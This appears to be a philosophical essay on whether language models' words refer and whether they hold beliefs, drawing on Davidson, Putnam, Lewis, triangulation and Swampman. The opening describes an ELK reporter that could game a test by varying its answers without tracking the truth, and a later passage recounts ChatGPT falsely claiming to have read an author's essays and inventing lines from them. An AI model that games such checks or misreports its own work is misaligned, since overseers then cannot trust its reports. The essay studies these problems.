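The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers telling the reporters apart by rewarding a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This should count against a human simulator, which keeps saying that the diamond is safe as long as the video looks normal. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick one of the many stories that would fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without tracking where the diamond was.

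Another approach trains the model without human answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this can match or exceed training on human labels on a variety of tasks. The model has no human mistakes to copy at that stage, but nothing in the training distinguishes truth from other patterns. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes an earlier finding that one method that uses no human labels, which looks for internal signals that behave consistently, can detect whether a statement agrees with a character in the prompt rather than whether it is correct.

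*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training with imperfect judges by telling the model how good the oversight is, across a range from poor to better, and then asking for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. This could work if the model extrapolates correctly to ideal oversight, but no human can supply examples from that end of the range to check its answers against. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a formal treatment of the problem, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) still describe giving answers that people would judge true as a natural way for training to generalise.

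Experiments that use a small model as the fallible judge are more encouraging. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on a smaller model's answers, some of which were wrong, and then tested them on new questions. Among the questions that the small model got wrong but the larger models could answer when trained on correct answers, the larger models got 71.9% right. So a model trained on a fallible judge's answers doesn't always learn the judge's mistakes. However, the small model's mistakes may have been fairly irregular, and a popular human misconception is probably easier to learn because it also appears throughout the training text.

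### Text that the facts have corrected

Someone who thinks that models are mostly right could reply that human text reflects facts as well as opinions. People wrote that water boils at a lower temperature on mountains because it does, and cooks who believed otherwise ended up with undercooked beans. If the facts had been different, the text would have been different, and so would the model's answer. When the woman and the model agree about boiling water, the behaviour of water is a cause of both their beliefs, and neither needs to have copied the other.

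This is a good reply where mistakes have quick, obvious consequences and many people can notice them. A wrong train time annoys passengers, and a program with a serious bug doesn't run. Mathematics also has clear ways to catch errors, and *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found no meaningful sycophancy in that domain in GPT-5.2 and similar models. Sycophancy was most pronounced where questions were more ambiguous and the models were less confident.

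Text can also carry information that its readers don't notice. In a test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, models were better than people at guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing. A model could therefore learn true things from human text that no human judge taught it, and be right in some cases where its interpreter is wrong.

The reply is much weaker for beliefs that people rarely test. Hardly anyone measures a hair before and after shaving, so that mistake can last for generations. Old text also can't help with the woman's key, because nothing written last year depends on where her brother put it this morning.

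Also, people can correct only the errors they notice. As they remove these from textbooks, websites and models' answers, those sources become more accurate, but a larger proportion of the remaining errors are ones that people don't notice. An interpreter is likely to miss them for the same reason everyone else did. If a commonly used dose has harmed many children, doctors have probably corrected it in the books that both the nurse and the model learned from. But a wrong dose of a rare drug with slow effects may still be in all of those books.

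## If a model's sentences come out true, is it settled what its words refer to?

Suppose an interpreter avoids the problem of shared mistakes by checking a model's sentences against records that neither she nor the model produced, and finds that nearly all of the sentences are true. Quine, Davidson and another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam, argued that she still doesn't know what the model's words refer to, even though it seems that a sentence about a key could hardly be true if "key" referred to something else. A great many ways of assigning things to a speaker's words make exactly the same sentences true. Philosophers call this the permutation argument, since a permutation is a rearrangement of a set of things.

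### Three objects and two predicates

Suppose a small language has three names, "Key", "Letter" and "Ring", and two predicates, "is metal" and "is in the box". The key is metal and is in the box. The letter is paper and is in the drawer, next to the ring, which is also metal.

We can now change what the names refer to, so that "Key" refers to the letter, "Letter" to the ring and "Ring" to the key. If we changed only the names, "Key is metal" would become false, because it would be about a sheet of paper. We therefore change the predicates in the same way, so that any predicate that applied to the key now applies to the letter, and so on.

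| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Rearranged interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Key" | the key | the letter |
| "Letter" | the letter | the ring |
| "Ring" | the ring | the key |
| "is metal" | applies to the key and the ring | applies to the letter and the key |
| "is in the box" | applies to the key | applies to the letter |

"Key is metal" is still true, because "Key" now refers to the letter and "is metal" now applies to the letter. "Letter is metal" is still false, because "Letter" now refers to the ring and "is metal" does not now apply to the ring. The other four simple sentences also keep their truth values.

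The general reason is short. Let f be the rearrangement, which never sends two objects to the same place. If a name used to refer to the object a, it now refers to f(a). If a predicate used to apply to the things in a set F, it now applies to the set f(F), which contains f(x) for every x in F. And

a is in F if and only if f(a) is in f(F)

so no sentence that combines a name with a predicate can change from true to false. The same method works for relations such as "is heavier than", and for sentences with "every" and "some". Three objects allow five rearrangements besides the ordinary interpretation, and ten objects allow more than 3.6 million.

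Moving things around doesn't expose the odd interpretation either. If the brother moves the key to the drawer, "Key is in the box" becomes false on the ordinary interpretation. On the rearranged one, "is in the box" applies to whatever the rule pairs with something in the box. The box is now empty, so the predicate applies to nothing and the sentence is false on this interpretation too. A test of whether a model's reports track the facts would therefore give the same result on both. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet the sentence keeps its usual truth value in every possible situation.

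A model's training text has the same problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but a wildly different interpretation. If these people had written the same text, a model would plausibly have learned the same weights from it. They could have written it because, by the permutation argument, speakers of a rearranged English would hold the same sentences true in the same circumstances and so would have no reason to write anything different.

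### Davidson accepts the result

Davidson accepted this conclusion. In *The Inscrutability of Reference* (1979) he supposes that everything has exactly one shadow. On one scheme, "Wilt" refers to a man and "is tall" applies to tall things. On another, "Wilt" refers to the man's shadow and "is tall" applies to the shadows of tall things. "Wilt is tall" is true in the same circumstances either way. Davidson thought that no evidence could favour one scheme over the other, and that there was no further fact about which one was correct. He compared the choice to that between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers to record the same temperatures.

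On his view, an interpreter has to find out when whole sentences are true. She assigns referents to words only to work this out, so any assignment that gives the right results for sentences will do.

So the argument from charity shows less about what a model's words refer to than it seemed to. Davidson's claim that a simple sentence is about its usual cause determines when "lá se vai um gato" is true, but not whether "gato" refers to cats or to their shadows. The sentence's truth still depends on what happens in the yard, so in one sense the man is talking about the world. But there is no single relation between his word and a kind of animal.

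### Some groupings are more natural than others

David Lewis thought this conclusion was absurd. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he argued that truth is only one of the things that make an interpretation good. An interpretation is also better when it assigns more natural groupings to the speaker's words. Metal things are alike in how they conduct electricity, melt and bend. The letter and the key have little in common except that our rule put them together. So an interpretation on which "is metal" applies to metal things is better than the rearranged one, even though both make the same sentences true.

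Putnam's objection to any such proposal was that "natural" is also a word, so a rearranged interpretation can change its meaning too, making its own groupings count as "natural". Lewis answered that the constraint does not depend on what anyone means by "natural". An interpretation has to pick out groupings that really are natural, whether or not the speaker has a word for this, so redefining the word doesn't help a rearranged interpretation meet the constraint.

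This seems to me the right kind of reply to Putnam's trick, but Lewis still has to explain why reference should favour natural groupings at all.

 

Lewis's constraint doesn't depend on the interpreter, who can be wrong about which groupings are natural. He applied it to beliefs as well as words. The constraint can also make a speaker's statement false. A prospector who holds up a lump of pyrite and says "That's gold" would be right if "gold" applied to both gold and pyrite. But the element gold is a far more natural kind than a grouping of the two, so the better interpretation takes "gold" to mean only the element, which makes him wrong.

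Naturalness helps less with things like contracts and birthdays, and hardly at all with the names of particular people. When a name could refer to either of two mathematicians, neither is a more natural candidate than the other.

### How a name reaches someone who knows nothing

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer*, discuss such a name. Luke has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads in a single sentence that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no workable set of axioms settles every question about whole numbers). He then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

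If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of Luke's word, which reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano. On this externalist account, reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam gave another well-known example. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he is wrong, because his word refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

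A language model's training text also has a history. People wrote "Peano" in it because of Peano, whether or not the model can find this out. So if the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to him, its word refers to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen think models look more like Luke than like the ants, since models use language in ordinary ways, but they leave open whether models belong to such a community.

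They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. Izzy learns to hold fairly normal conversations. Most people would probably accept that when he writes "Peano", he refers to Peano, even though the screen is his only contact with the world. But Izzy is a human being with thoughts and wishes, so someone who doubts that models have these could accept the example and still deny that it shows a model's words refer.

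Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, tries to explain what a model's words refer to without appealing to thoughts and wishes. He starts from the American philosopher Saul Kripke's picture of names, in which someone first gives a person a name and others then pass it along. Kripke added that to join this chain, a speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor.

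Koch assumes that models have no intentions, so they can't meet this condition as Kripke states it. But he thinks the intention matters only because it keeps the new use of a name in line with the old one. After that, people mostly use the name automatically, and it keeps referring to the same person unless they decide to change that. In a model, training takes the place of the first intention, because developers build models to use words as the training text uses them. A chatbot can also pick up a name from a user's message. If the woman with the key mentions her brother by name, the chatbot's reply could refer to him for the rest of that conversation.

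On both versions, whether a word refers doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the model. But both are accounts of words, and neither shows that the model has a belief about Peano, or even that the model itself refers to him. They also have trouble with names a model has just made up, since nobody has used them before.

### Does referring take an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that Koch and Mandelkern and Linzen have left out something necessary. Suppose Sita sees a shape stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is in fact a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her words would be true on the interpretation that suits the scene best. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helps to determine what "bat" means here. (A charitable interpreter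 who looked only at this sentence would get it wrong.)

They extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could mean many things, and a speaker has to connect it with one set of conventions. The speaker needn't do this consciously. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal corresponds to the word and explains why she says it.

They argue that models have nothing like this. A model breaks text into fragments that often don't match words, and it learns which fragments tend to follow which. The same kind of network could learn from protein sequences instead, and nothing in its calculations would show whether it was processing text or proteins. They add that a model gives "bat" the same string of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket. People can still learn truths from a model's output, but only by pretending that a competent speaker produced it.

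The claim about "bat" is mistaken about how these networks work. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that a model starts with fixed numbers for each fragment of text but then adjusts them to the surrounding text. Training leads "racket" to produce different activity near "tennis" and "serve" than near "din" and "banging". There is good evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way. That doesn't show what either pattern refers to, so the rest of the objection still stands. But the externalists never claimed that anyone could tell what words refer to from the network's activity alone. They look to the history of the text instead.

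The disagreement is therefore about whether that history can give a speaker's words their reference without any intention on the speaker's part. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some very light, implicit intention may be necessary, and warn against requiring more of models than of young children.

### Designers' purposes

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names*, locates the intention in the people who build models. He and his son are both named Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind, because the purposes behind the system are enough to determine which one. A thermostat has no intentions either, but its makers designed it to display the true temperature. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its developers similarly designed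 it to produce true and relevant answers.

He rejects Koch's appeal to chains of communication. In his view, training uses people's posts only as data about word sequences, much as a researcher might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. This comparison understates what a model learns. The count of "and" would be the same whatever Kant had believed, but a model connects "Peano" with axioms for arithmetic because people wrote about Peano's axioms.

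Stone and Stojnić raise a different difficulty for explanations based on design. Nobody decides what each of a chatbot's phrases will convey, as programmers do for a form letter, and a general aim of producing true answers doesn't explain why "Peano" refers to Peano. Wheeler suggests that a model in effect treats names as descriptions, which can be very detailed. If so, a model that had learned only Luke's one false sentence would seem to refer to Gödel. A real model has learned many true things about Peano and would probably refer to him, but on this account it couldn't do so without getting a fair amount right about him.

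### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić don't appeal to any intentions in defending the view that chatbots' sentences have meaning. They argue that even people's sentences don't need intentions to have meaning. Suppose a trivia contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She didn't intend to say "rats", but she has still said something false about rats and will lose the point.

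They explain this by how people produce speech. The brain selects a word from a mental store through a fast, automatic process that sometimes goes wrong. Which word a person has produced depends on which item this process selected and on the history connecting that item to the word's first use. The word then has its ordinary meaning. Sita's "bat" fits this explanation too, since the process presumably selected the word for the animal.

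Models also learn words from text with the right history and select them by a mechanical process, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that the models' words have ordinary meanings. A chess program's moves count as chess moves for a similar reason, although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

Pronouns are harder, because "she" can refer to almost any woman. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle these cases more often than people think. They use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler, in which someone says that Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, "and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Listeners tend to take "her" to mean Reagan and hear a mistake about his gender, although it would be more charitable to take it to mean Thatcher. If such a rule can override both charity and the speaker's intention, a model's lack of intentions matters less.

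Someone who sides with Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that slips make sense only where people usually mean what they say, and that a community in which nobody ever intended anything might have no words. That seems plausible, but models learned from a community that does have intentions, so the reply doesn't show that each new speaker must have them.

Stone and Stojnić insist that a sentence can be meaningful and still be bad. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays, and it produced the claim that it had read every word, along with lines she had never written. We can call the claim false only because it has a meaning. Their account, like the others based on a word's history, doesn't depend on an interpreter, and it concerns sentences, not beliefs.

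### What training selects for

The accounts so far mostly concern public words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask instead how the strings of numbers inside a model could be about anything. They build on a puzzle from Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined trying to learn Chinese from just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

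People use "grounding" for several solutions to this puzzle. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish links to things in the world, to sensory or motor states, to other words, to a shared understanding with other speakers, and to a body of knowledge. They argue that only the link to things in the world addresses the puzzle. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees, although he thinks the puzzle remains unsolved.

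Their own solution requires that an internal state carry information about something in the world and that it was selected because it carries that information. Biological function works similarly. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive. A heart that pumps badly still has that function.

In a model, selection happens through training. Suppose a pattern of activity carries information about the temperature at which water boils on mountains, and feedback strengthened the pattern because it led to correct answers. The pattern would then have the function of carrying that information. If it later went wrong, it would still be about boiling water but would misrepresent it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that feedback from people makes some models good candidates for this kind of grounding. A model doesn't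 need a camera or a body for this, and having them wouldn't be enough.

This account covers internal states and doesn't depend on a present interpreter. It also requires some past success, since training can't select a state for carrying information that it never carried. But it is often unclear what training selected the state for. Biologists and philosophers have a similar problem with frogs, which snap at flies and also at small dark pellets. Evolution may have selected a state in the frog's brain for detecting flies, or for detecting anything small, dark and moving. The frog is mistaken about a pellet only if the state was selected for detecting flies.

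Human raters create the same problem for models, because in most training cases a true answer is also one that the rater accepts. Training may have selected an internal state for carrying information about a drug's safe dose, or about what raters accept. Suppose the model gives the nurse a wrong answer that raters would accept. On the first description, the state misrepresents the dose, but on the second it may be accurate about what raters accept. The first description is more plausible where raters checked the answers, because the facts then help to explain the favourable feedback. Where raters merely approved of what sounded right, the account may not settle what the state is about.

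### Relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think this attention to reference is misplaced. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. We understand "postage stamp" without having considered all these possible stamps, because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and reference is another aspect of meaning that only some concepts have.

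People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a model may be able to recover many of the relations between those concepts from it. Piantadosi and Hill cite Abdou and colleagues (2021), who found that a model trained only on text had recovered important parts of how colours relate to each other. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model's internal states can have meaning whether or not anyone interprets them.

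Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same relations can occur in systems with no meaning. For example, the logical rules for "and" also describe an electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on. The permutation argument raises a similar problem for Piantadosi and Hill's further claim that the right relations let us determine what a concept refers to. A rearranged interpretation keeps every relation among sentences, so those relations can't rule it out.

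Relations can narrow down what words refer to much further once something else has fixed a few of the referents. In the tiny language, suppose we know that "Key" refers to the key and that "is metal" applies to the key and the ring. "Ring is metal" is true, so "Ring" must refer to the ring, the only metal thing left. "Letter" then has to refer to the letter, so fixing what these two expressions refer to rules out all five rearrangements. A real language would need many more fixed expressions, because a few predicates can't tell apart the countless objects it describes. But Piantadosi and Hill also cite a study by Patel and Pavlick (2021) in which models needed only a few examples to match what they had learned from text with real colours and directions.

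### Wrong about the right man

The accounts differ in how much they could tell someone about a model's beliefs.

| Account | Does reference depend on the interpreter? | What it covers | Does it imply truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: any scheme that gets the sentences right | The choice of scheme is hers | Words and beliefs | Yes, mostly true beliefs |
| Lewis: natural kinds | No | Words and beliefs | No, and it can count against the speaker |
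| Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch: a word's history | No | Public words | No |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye: the speaker's intentions | No | Words and the concepts behind them | No |
| Wheeler: designers' purposes | No | Public words | Perhaps some, if names work like descriptions |
| Stone and Stojnić: the word selected and its history | No | Public words | No |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière: function from training | No, though raters influence it | Internal states | Only some success during training |
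| Piantadosi and Hill: relations among concepts | No | Internal states | No |

Luke's message about Peano shows that the interpretation that makes a statement true can get the reference wrong. Luke has made one statement, and it is true if "Peano" refers to Gödel, so Wilson's version of charity, which counts true statements, implies that Luke is talking about Gödel. Nearly everyone would say this is wrong. A defender of charity could reply that Luke also believes his word refers to the man other people call Peano, and could give this belief more weight. But that belief picks out Peano only because of how other people use the name, so the history of the word still determines its reference.

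A model could be in Luke's position. Suppose its training text had repeated the false sentence about Peano thousands of times, and it gave the same answer however anyone asked. If Koch or Stone and Stojnić are right, its word "Peano" would still refer to Peano, and what it said about him would be false. Davidson could accept this as a local mistake. Even so, someone who has shown that a model's words refer to real people and things still has to find out whether what it says about them is true. The nurse's model, for example, could refer to the drug she is about to give the child and still give the wrong dose.

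## Can a second observer and a shared object fix what a model is talking about?

When a cat crosses the yard in Recife, the cat is one of several usual causes of the man's "Lá se vai um gato". Light bounces off the cat, a small patch of it lands on his retina, and signals run along his optic nerve. The chain also goes back through the cat's ancestors to whatever produced the first cats. Every link comes before the sentence as regularly as the cat does, so the interpreter can't tell which link the sentence is about from Davidson's rule that the simplest sentences are about their usual causes.

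If the interpreter took the sentence to be about patches of light, the man would count as right even on the evening he mistook an opossum for a cat, because the opossum produced the usual sort of patch. An interpreter who picked causes close enough to the nerves could make nearly everyone right about nearly everything, but their beliefs would no longer be about what is in the yard.

The cat also has many aspects. It is an animal, a furry thing and a thing that moves, and the man might be responding to any of these. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, calls this the aspect problem, and uses "the distance problem" for the question of how far along the chain to look. Davidson used triangulation to try to solve both problems and to explain how a creature could have the idea of being mistaken.

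### Where two chains of causes meet

If the interpreter stands beside the man as the cat passes, different light reaches each of them and acts on separate eyes and nerves. The two causal chains, traced outwards from their responses, meet at the cat. She also hears him speak and he sees her turn her head, and after enough mornings each can match the other's responses with the things that prompt their own. Davidson concluded that their thoughts are about the cause the two chains share. If the man had always been alone, there would be only one chain, and Davidson thought nothing could then make his responses about the cat instead of something at the surface of his skin.

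Davidson did not think that a shared cause was enough for thought. Two lionesses hunting a gazelle watch the gazelle and each other, and adjust to both. Verheggen, in her essay in the collection edited by Amoretti and colleagues, explains that for Davidson the lionesses are responding to the gazelle but have no concept of a gazelle. He thought that only creatures that talk to each other about what they are responding to can have such a concept.

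Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, objects that the chains of causes leading to two people's responses usually meet in more than one place. If two people watching the news both gasp, the light from the screen, the signal in the cable and a flood on the other side of the world all caused both gasps. Choosing the nearest shared cause doesn't help, because the viewers would then be thinking about the light in front of the screen, as Ludwig (2020) points out in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. Considering more cases doesn't help either, since a similar chain leads to their responses every evening.

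A second observer also does little to settle which aspect of the cat matters, because two people can respond to furry things as easily as one can. Davidson answered that humans naturally find some things alike, partly because of how they evolved. Ludwig accepts that people interpret each other this way, but he thinks it undermines Davidson's project, because the interpreter is then assuming that the speaker finds the same things alike as she does, which goes beyond the facts any outsider could observe. This assumption is safe for another human, but a creature that sensed magnetic fields might sort its surroundings quite differently.

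A language model has no evolved senses, so an interpreter can't assume that it sorts things as she does. But it learned from text by people who sort things her way, and the study of colour that Piantadosi and Hill cite suggests that text preserves some of the similarities people perceive. If Ludwig is right, though, she has to find out by experiment whether the model sorts things as she does, because nothing in the nature of thought guarantees it.

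### The idea of being wrong

Davidson first used triangulation in 1982, to explain the idea of error. If someone believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty, he understands that his belief was one thing and the state of his pocket another. Davidson thought nobody could have beliefs without this understanding. He compared a creature that has never communicated to a man bolted to the ground, who can tell an object's direction but can't work out its distance without taking a bearing from a second place. Davidson thought the creature likewise needs a second point of view to make sense of being wrong, and that only someone it talks to can provide one.

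Ludwig answers that a person can provide her own second point of view by looking again later. A walker thinks she sees a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later she is closer and sees a small, withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs, and she can conclude without talking to anyone that she was wrong about the man.

Ludwig adds that a second creature doesn't need to speak either. We say that a dog barking up the wrong tree believes the squirrel is up there, and we have no better way to explain its behavior. Davidson doubted that dogs have beliefs, but he can't assume this in an argument meant to show that thought requires language.

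### Robin, Friday and the blackberry bush

Verheggen and Robert Myers defend Davidson in a 2016 book, *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*. In her part, Verheggen joins Davidson's two uses of triangulation into one argument. She thinks the aspect problem requires a second creature but the distance problem doesn't. The causes alone don't settle which of them count as alike, so the thinker has to help settle it by how she classifies them. To do this, the thinker must distinguish things that seem alike to her from things that are alike.

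Verheggen thinks that someone who had always been alone couldn't make this distinction. If she went back to a blackberry bush and found no berries, she might decide that the bush was now empty or that she had come to a different bush. Whichever she decided would seem right to her. Two pickers who disagree about the bush have to settle the matter by something other than either one's word.

Ludwig replies that the consequences of a lone picker's mistakes will often show her that she was wrong. He also asks what the second picker adds. He imagines Robin, who forms by chance from sand, seawater and coconuts on a desert island and is a physical duplicate of a person. Robin seems to pick blackberries, complains aloud when they run out, and arranges rocks on the beach to spell "HELP". The obvious way to interpret her is as we would interpret the original person if she were stranded there.

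Friday, a duplicate of the original person's best friend, appears on the far side of the island. If a bizarre interpretation also fits everything Robin does, a matching one should fit Friday. When the two meet and argue about a bush, the bizarre interpretations should fit together as well as the ordinary ones do. So adding Friday makes no difference to whether Robin's behaviour settles what she thinks.

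Verheggen answers that Ludwig assumes too much by imagining someone who already makes sounds that we can easily interpret as English, when the question is what enables her to mean anything by them. Verheggen also denies that an observer could interpret Robin and Friday just by watching, because without interacting with them the observer couldn't tell which aspects of the bush they were responding to.

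They also disagree about whether anything has to settle what thoughts are about. Ludwig points out that being about things might just be a basic feature of minds. Verheggen replies that philosophers shouldn't give up on an explanation so soon.

Ludwig has the better argument about whether a second person is necessary. Hunger doesn't depend on what the picker decides, and two pickers can agree on the wrong bush. But Verheggen is right that an interpreter should interact with a speaker if she can, because she will learn more about what the speaker means by presenting new cases, disagreeing and seeing how the speaker responds than by only reading a transcript.

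Their dispute affects the first premise of the argument about AI systems, that anything an interpreter could correctly interpret as having beliefs does have them. Verheggen thinks that being interpretable was never enough for Davidson, and that a speaker must actually have triangulated with someone. Ludwig thinks the capacity to triangulate might be enough, since we find out which concepts a person has from what she can do, not from how she came to be able to do it. On that view, a model that could sort out a disagreement with a person about a shared object might already have what it needs to have beliefs before any such disagreement took place.

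### Swampman

Davidson thought that history mattered, and in 1987 he described a creature much like Robin to show why. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write articles on radical interpretation.

*On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) quotes a passage in which Davidson grants that no one can tell his copy from him. But he says that the copy "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". In the fuller version that Language Log's *Retraction Watch* reproduces, he also denies that it can know his friends' names or remember his house, since it has never met the friends or seen the house. He doesn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

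Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which its author's colleagues gave Swampman as their most important reason for rejecting teleosemantics. On teleosemantic theories, mental states get their content from functions that evolution and learning have given them. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of models is similar, but training takes the place of evolution.

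It is easier to accept that Swampman can't remember Davidson's friends than that it has no thoughts at all. Even on Davidson's view, Swampman could presumably acquire thoughts about the people and objects it encountered after leaving the swamp.

Swampman also seems to be a problem for interpretationism, because an interpreter who knew only its behaviour would attribute Davidson's beliefs to it. Davidson could answer that a fully informed interpreter would know where it came from.

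Unlike Swampman, a trained language model has abilities that come from what people wrote. A copy of its weights resembles the original because someone copied them, not by coincidence. But the model's history consists of contact with text. If history helps determine what beliefs are about, a model's beliefs might be about text too.

### About the key or about the notes

Suppose a model's only information about the woman's key comes from her notes. An interpreter could take "The key is in the box" to be about the key, or take it to be true whenever the notes record the key as being in the box. In the four cases below, the model repeats whatever is written in the notes.

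| What happens | The model's report | Is it true if it is about the key? | Is it true if it is about the notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in the box, and the notes say so | "In the box" | Yes | Yes |
| The brother moves the key to the drawer, and nobody changes the notes | "In the box" | No | Yes |
| The woman moves the key to the drawer and changes the notes | "In the drawer" | Yes | Yes |
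| The key is in the box, but the woman types "drawer" by mistake | "In the drawer" | No | Yes |

All four reports are true if they are about the notes, but only two are true if they are about the key. Unlike the rearranged interpretations in the permutation argument, these two differ in how many reports they make true, so an interpreter who only wanted to make the model right would choose the notes. She could also interpret what the model learned in training as being about text. "Shaving makes hair grow back thicker" would be true if it meant that people often write this. The model would then have mostly true beliefs, but they would be of little use to someone who wanted to know about hair.

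The fact that text is the nearest regular cause of what the model says isn't enough to show that the model is talking about text. Patches of light are a nearer cause of what the man in Recife says than cats are, and more of his sentences would be true if they were about light. If we still think he is talking about cats, we need some further reason to think the model is talking about text.

One reason to think he is talking about cats is that the patches of light have little else in common. He sees cats from the side, from behind and half hidden by a wall, and sometimes he only hears them. Training text can be similarly varied. The fact that water boils at a lower temperature on mountains appears in different words in cookbooks, physics textbooks and climbers' letters, and it appears in all of them because of how water behaves. This variety doesn't rule out that the model's belief is about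 a long list of possible sentences, but Lewis's preference for natural groupings counts against that interpretation, just as it counts against a list of patches of light. The preference helps less with the key, because the model's only source is one woman's notes.

The interpretation also has to fit the model's other statements. For example, a model can say that the notes place the key in the box but may be out of date. If "The key is in the box" meant only that the notes place it there, it would be hard to explain what the notes could be wrong about. An interpreter could look for a more complicated meaning to do with text, but it would have to fit every remark the model made about mistakes in text. The ordinary interpretation already fits these remarks.

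Grandy's principle of humanity also supports interpreting the model as talking about the key, since a person who knew of the key only from letters would have beliefs about it, some of them false. But that person would probably have handled other keys, unlike a model trained only on text.

### One world or three

M. Beatrice Fazi has proposed, more radically, that a model has a world of its own. In a 2024 article, she argued that language models produce real language by combining its pieces into an organised whole. She thinks that, because a model has no senses, this whole represents "a world" inside the model rather than the world outside it.

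Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, answers with Davidson's 1974 argument that we couldn't make sense of a language completely untranslatable into our own. Davidson argues that to recognise something as a language, we must be able to translate much of it, and we then treat its speakers as talking about many of the same things as we do. Denson applies this to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models sometimes produce. He argues that we can recognise these as mistakes only if we take most of what the model says to be about our world. He thinks that people serve as models' senses, because people's writing connects models to that world. He doesn't claim that models believe anything.

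Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that people, not the model, find hallucinations mistaken. The model produces a likely continuation of the text whether or not the result is true. In her view, people and models share only tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and the things people take those tokens to refer to may mean nothing to the model. She says that the model's outputs are true from its own perspective as long as they fit its representations. If aliens landed on Earth, they would bring their own world, and we would have to build a shared one with them. Fazi thinks there are likewise three worlds here: the machines', ours and a shared one.

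Denson has a good argument against a completely separate world, but it doesn't show that models talk about keys. Notes and training text are in our world too, so an interpreter could agree with him and still translate everything a model says as being about text. Fazi's account of truth is harder to defend. By her standard, the model that gets kidney disease backwards would be right about every patient, as long as its answers fit its own representations. She could accept this, because she doesn't think the model refers to patients. But then it would be clearer to call its answers consistent than true.

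### When only the user can see the object

The woman opens the box, finds it empty and tells the model. This is a little like triangulation, in that two parties respond to an object and to each other, but the key affects the model through the woman. The words on the screen are also a shared cause, and they are nearer to both of them than the key is, like the light in front of Ludwig's television. If she and the model disagree about the key, the model has only her word to go on, so they can't settle the disagreement in the way Verheggen requires.

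However, people often talk about things that only one of them can see, as when a friend on the phone discusses the key. Verheggen, in the collection by Amoretti and colleagues, explains that not every word needs its own triangle, because people can explain many words using others. But Davidson did require that a person's history lead back "directly or indirectly" to triangulation. The friend has handled keys in the company of other people. A text-trained model hasn't, although the people who wrote the text have. Davidson's phrase doesn't settle whether their experience counts as part of the model's indirect history, which is close to the question of whether the model's words inherit their reference.

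The woman and the model can triangulate on the notes themselves. If the model says that the third line contains a spelling mistake, she can look at the line and disagree, and the model can check it again. So for a model that only receives text, triangulation is clearest when the subject is text.

### When both can see the object

Many current systems also take in images. The woman could point her phone's camera at the open drawer. If the model says there is a key beside the letter and she says it is a bottle opener, the model can ask her to turn it over so they can both look for teeth. The camera gives the model a source of information about the object that doesn't depend on her description.

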